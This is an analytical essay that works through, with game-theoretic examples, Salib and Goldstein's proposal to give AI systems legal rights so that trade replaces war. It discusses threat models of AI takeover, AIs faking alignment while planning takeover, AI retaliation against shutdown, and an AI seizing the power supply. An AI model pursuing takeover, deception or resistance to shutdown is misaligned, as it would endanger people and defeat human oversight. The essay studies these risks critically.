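A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals, such as computing power in exchange for a vaccine. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could get from a surprise attack. The choice between war and lasting trade then looks like this:

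| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | over 5,000 each |

This is a stag hunt, as Salib and Goldstein point out, so mutual attack is still an equilibrium.

### How much trade is enough

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower value that players put on later gains, and say that including it would generally just mean that more deals are needed. That is true only if the discounting is very slight. If the first deal is worth 3 and each later deal is worth a fraction d of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. A 0.1% chance after each deal that trade will end limits the expected total to 3,000. Frequent trade can make up for discounting, and at a rate of 5% a year, 84 deals a year are enough. The result depends on how the yearly value of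 trade compares with the gain from an attack, and nobody has measured either.

The model also assumes that an attacker loses its earlier gains from trade. In the article's appendix, the game has three rounds, and in each a player can earn 4 by trading or 10 by being the only one to attack. Trading in all three rounds brings 12, so a player who attacks in the last round and ends with 10 is worse off. But if the attacker kept the 8 it had already earned, it would end with 18. Both sides would then attack in the last round. Expecting that, they would also attack in the round before, and so on back to the first. The same reasoning undermines a pause with a known end date. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that cooperation requires a game with no fixed number of rounds. Cooperation survives in their three-round example only because attackers lose what they have earned.

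Salib and Goldstein expect the players to choose trade over war partly because trade is risk-dominant, meaning that it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other side is equally likely to trade or attack. In their main example, trade is risk-dominant only if it is worth more than 6,000, not just more than 5,000. If trade is worth 5,001, a player should trade only if it is 99.9% sure that the other side will. If trade is worth 10,000, the player needs to be only 17% sure. In the appendix's example, neither equilibrium is risk-dominant.

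To build confidence, Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AI systems rights before they become dangerous, as a sign of good faith that requires humans to give something up. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a forum post that discusses their proposal, admits that granting rights to misaligned systems seems risky and would probably be very unpopular.

There is some evidence that trade promotes peace among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as to conflict. But peace also encourages trade, so the link alone doesn't show that trade causes peace. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The trial is better evidence of cause and effect, but it didn't measure whether trade reduced violence.

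### What humans could still sell

Trade can last only if humans have something AI systems want. Humans could sell resources at first, but Salib and Goldstein accept that human labour would have to stay valuable for trade to continue after that.

Salib and Goldstein think humans may remain better than AI systems at some tasks for longer than people expect. Even if AI systems become better at everything, humans may keep a comparative advantage in some tasks, meaning that they give up less by doing them than AI systems would. In one of their examples, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 to do it because she could earn $500 in that time.

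An AI might hire people for the same reason, depending on which resource it is short of. Suppose the AI would use one unit of energy to make a repair, and a human worker needs three units to live on while making it. If chips are scarce, the AI gains by hiring the worker and using its chips for something else. If energy is scarce, hiring the worker uses three times as much energy as having the AI make the repair. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy could have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and let humans die.

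A reader of the forum post *AI Rights for Human Safety* asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The authors replied that this depends largely on whether humans keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing some goods. But an AI can gain from hiring humans and still gain more by taking what they own. Suppose an AI is sure to win a fight, and that human property would be worth 10 a year to it and human labour 2 a year. The AI would then avoid fighting only if the cost of the fight, spread over the years it expected to hold the property, exceeded 8 a year.

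### When the balance of power shifts

Since war destroys resources, both sides should prefer some peaceful division of them to war. If war would destroy 20% of everything and each side has an even chance of winning, each expects 40% from fighting, so both would prefer an equal split. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two main reasons why rational states may still fight. They may hide or exaggerate their strength, or they may face a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both but one of them can't be trusted to keep it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both reasons to states racing to build superintelligence and treats the second as more important.

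The commitment problem can also arise between humans and AI systems, as in this example calculated here. There is a prize of 1 in each of two periods. Humans would win a fight with probability 0.8 in the first period but only 0.3 in the second. The winner keeps the prize from then on, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by c. If there is peace, trade adds g to the prize in each period.

- If humans fight now, they expect 2 × 0.8 − c, or 1.6 − c.
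- If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole prize now, which is 1 + g. In the second period, the AI could get 0.7 − c by fighting, so it won't accept less. That leaves 0.3 + g + c for humans, for a total of 1.3 + 2g + c.

Even if humans receive all the gains from trade, they prefer to fight now when c + g is below 0.15. With c and g both at 0.05, fighting is worth 1.55 to them and peace at most 1.45. A peaceful split of 1.65 for humans and 0.45 for the AI would be better for both than war, which is worth 0.35 to the AI. But humans can't rely on the AI to accept that split, because it could get 0.65 by fighting in the second period alone. If humans' odds of winning stayed at 0.8, this problem would disappear.

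Salib and Goldstein recognise that a shift in power can make humans want to attack early. They argue that contract rights avoid this problem because trade creates value, whereas basic protections only transfer it. In this example, trade keeps the peace only if the gains are large. With nine later periods instead of one and c still at 0.05, the gain needed rises from 0.10 to 0.42 per period, because a human victory now would secure the prize for all ten periods. In Salib and Goldstein's model, by contrast, more rounds favour peace because the reward for attacking is a fixed sum.

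Trade can also cause the shift in power. According to Wikisum's summary of Fearon's argument, states can't credibly promise to use the resources they gain by bargaining only for peaceful purposes. In the two-period example, if trade adds g to the prize in each period, it makes peace easier only if it lowers humans' later chance of winning by less than 2g. If g is 0.05, trade that lowers that chance by more than 0.10 makes war more likely.

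Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. AI systems could lose their contracts and property if they improved themselves without human oversight or bought weapons or political influence. With c and g at 0.05, such rules would prevent war in the example if they kept humans' later chance of winning at 0.4 or above instead of letting it fall to 0.3. The rules would have to remain effective against systems that were already growing stronger.

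*Against Coercion* (2026) argues for much broader rights, including protection from any interference that an AI system hasn't agreed to. It argues that without these rights, AI systems that have to fake agreement with human values will secretly plan a takeover. But protection from interference would make it harder to impose the limits that Salib and Goldstein rely on.

### When one side can win cheaply

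Salib and Goldstein's argument applies to AI systems of moderate power, which could seriously harm humans but would risk heavy losses in a war. Humans can control weaker systems without granting them rights. A much stronger system could win a war with almost no losses and would have nothing to gain from trade, so granting it rights would not keep it from attacking.

They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point, because it would need to win quickly, with almost no risk and without destroying the resources it wanted. Humans could make an attack less attractive with an off switch that worked only some of the time, or with a system that crippled the production of advanced chips if humans were losing. They think losing those chips might hurt AI systems far more than people.

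Rights could still increase the danger if a moderately powerful AI used its earnings to become powerful enough to win a conflict with few losses. Salib and Goldstein nevertheless conclude that rights, where they make a difference, are more likely to reduce the risk than to increase it, mainly because conflict is practically certain in their model when AIs have no rights.

That conclusion depends heavily on starting from a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose humans have a 50% chance of surviving a war with a moderately powerful AI and no chance against a much stronger one, and that granting AIs rights prevents war unless the AI becomes that strong. If war is certain without rights, as in the prisoner's dilemma, granting them improves humans' chances as long as the AI is less than 50% likely to become that strong. If war without rights is only 40% likely, humans already have an 80% chance of surviving,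 so granting rights helps only if the AI is less than 20% likely to become that strong.

### More than two players

Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as one player, which they argue may be realistic at first because copies of a single system could share goals and act together. In a draft about what they call the polarity problem, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model whether one AI system would eliminate its rivals. The first system succeeds if it can prepare an attack before the second catches up and prepares a defence. In one of their examples, the second system is 60 units of time behind on average, an attack takes 6 units to prepare and a defence takes 3, so a single winner is almost certain. If the lag is 15 and an attack takes 30, the chance of a single winner is only 0.3%.

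If each of ten AI systems independently had a 5% chance of preferring to attack humans, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one did. But an attacker might also have to fight the other nine, because they would lose their human trading partners if it won. Whether extra AI systems make war more likely therefore depends on whether they would defend humans, stay out or join the attack.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that several systems are safer than one. If each system has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a large group will probably include some that do, but a single winner probably won't share them. Humans might also gain influence by joining a coalition. But humans could die in a long war between AI systems, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a single winner could be safer if the risk of such wars is high enough.

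Competition between AI systems would also change how they and humans divide the gains from trade. If several offered the same vaccine, its price would fall. Humans would then have more reason to keep the peace, because they would gain more from each deal, but the AI systems would gain less and so have less reason to. An AI that earned 1.5 per deal instead of 3 would need 3,334 deals instead of 1,667 to earn more than it could by attacking.

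Humans aren't a single player either. Salib and Goldstein note that a company that shuts down a misaligned system gets the benefit, while most of the risk of retaliation falls on other people. If a shutdown is worth 10 to the company and creates an expected loss of 1,000 for humanity, of which the company bears 1, the company gains by shutting the system down. Peace could fail even if humans as a whole would gain from trade, unless the law restrains each company. A company in a country without such a law could still start the conflict.
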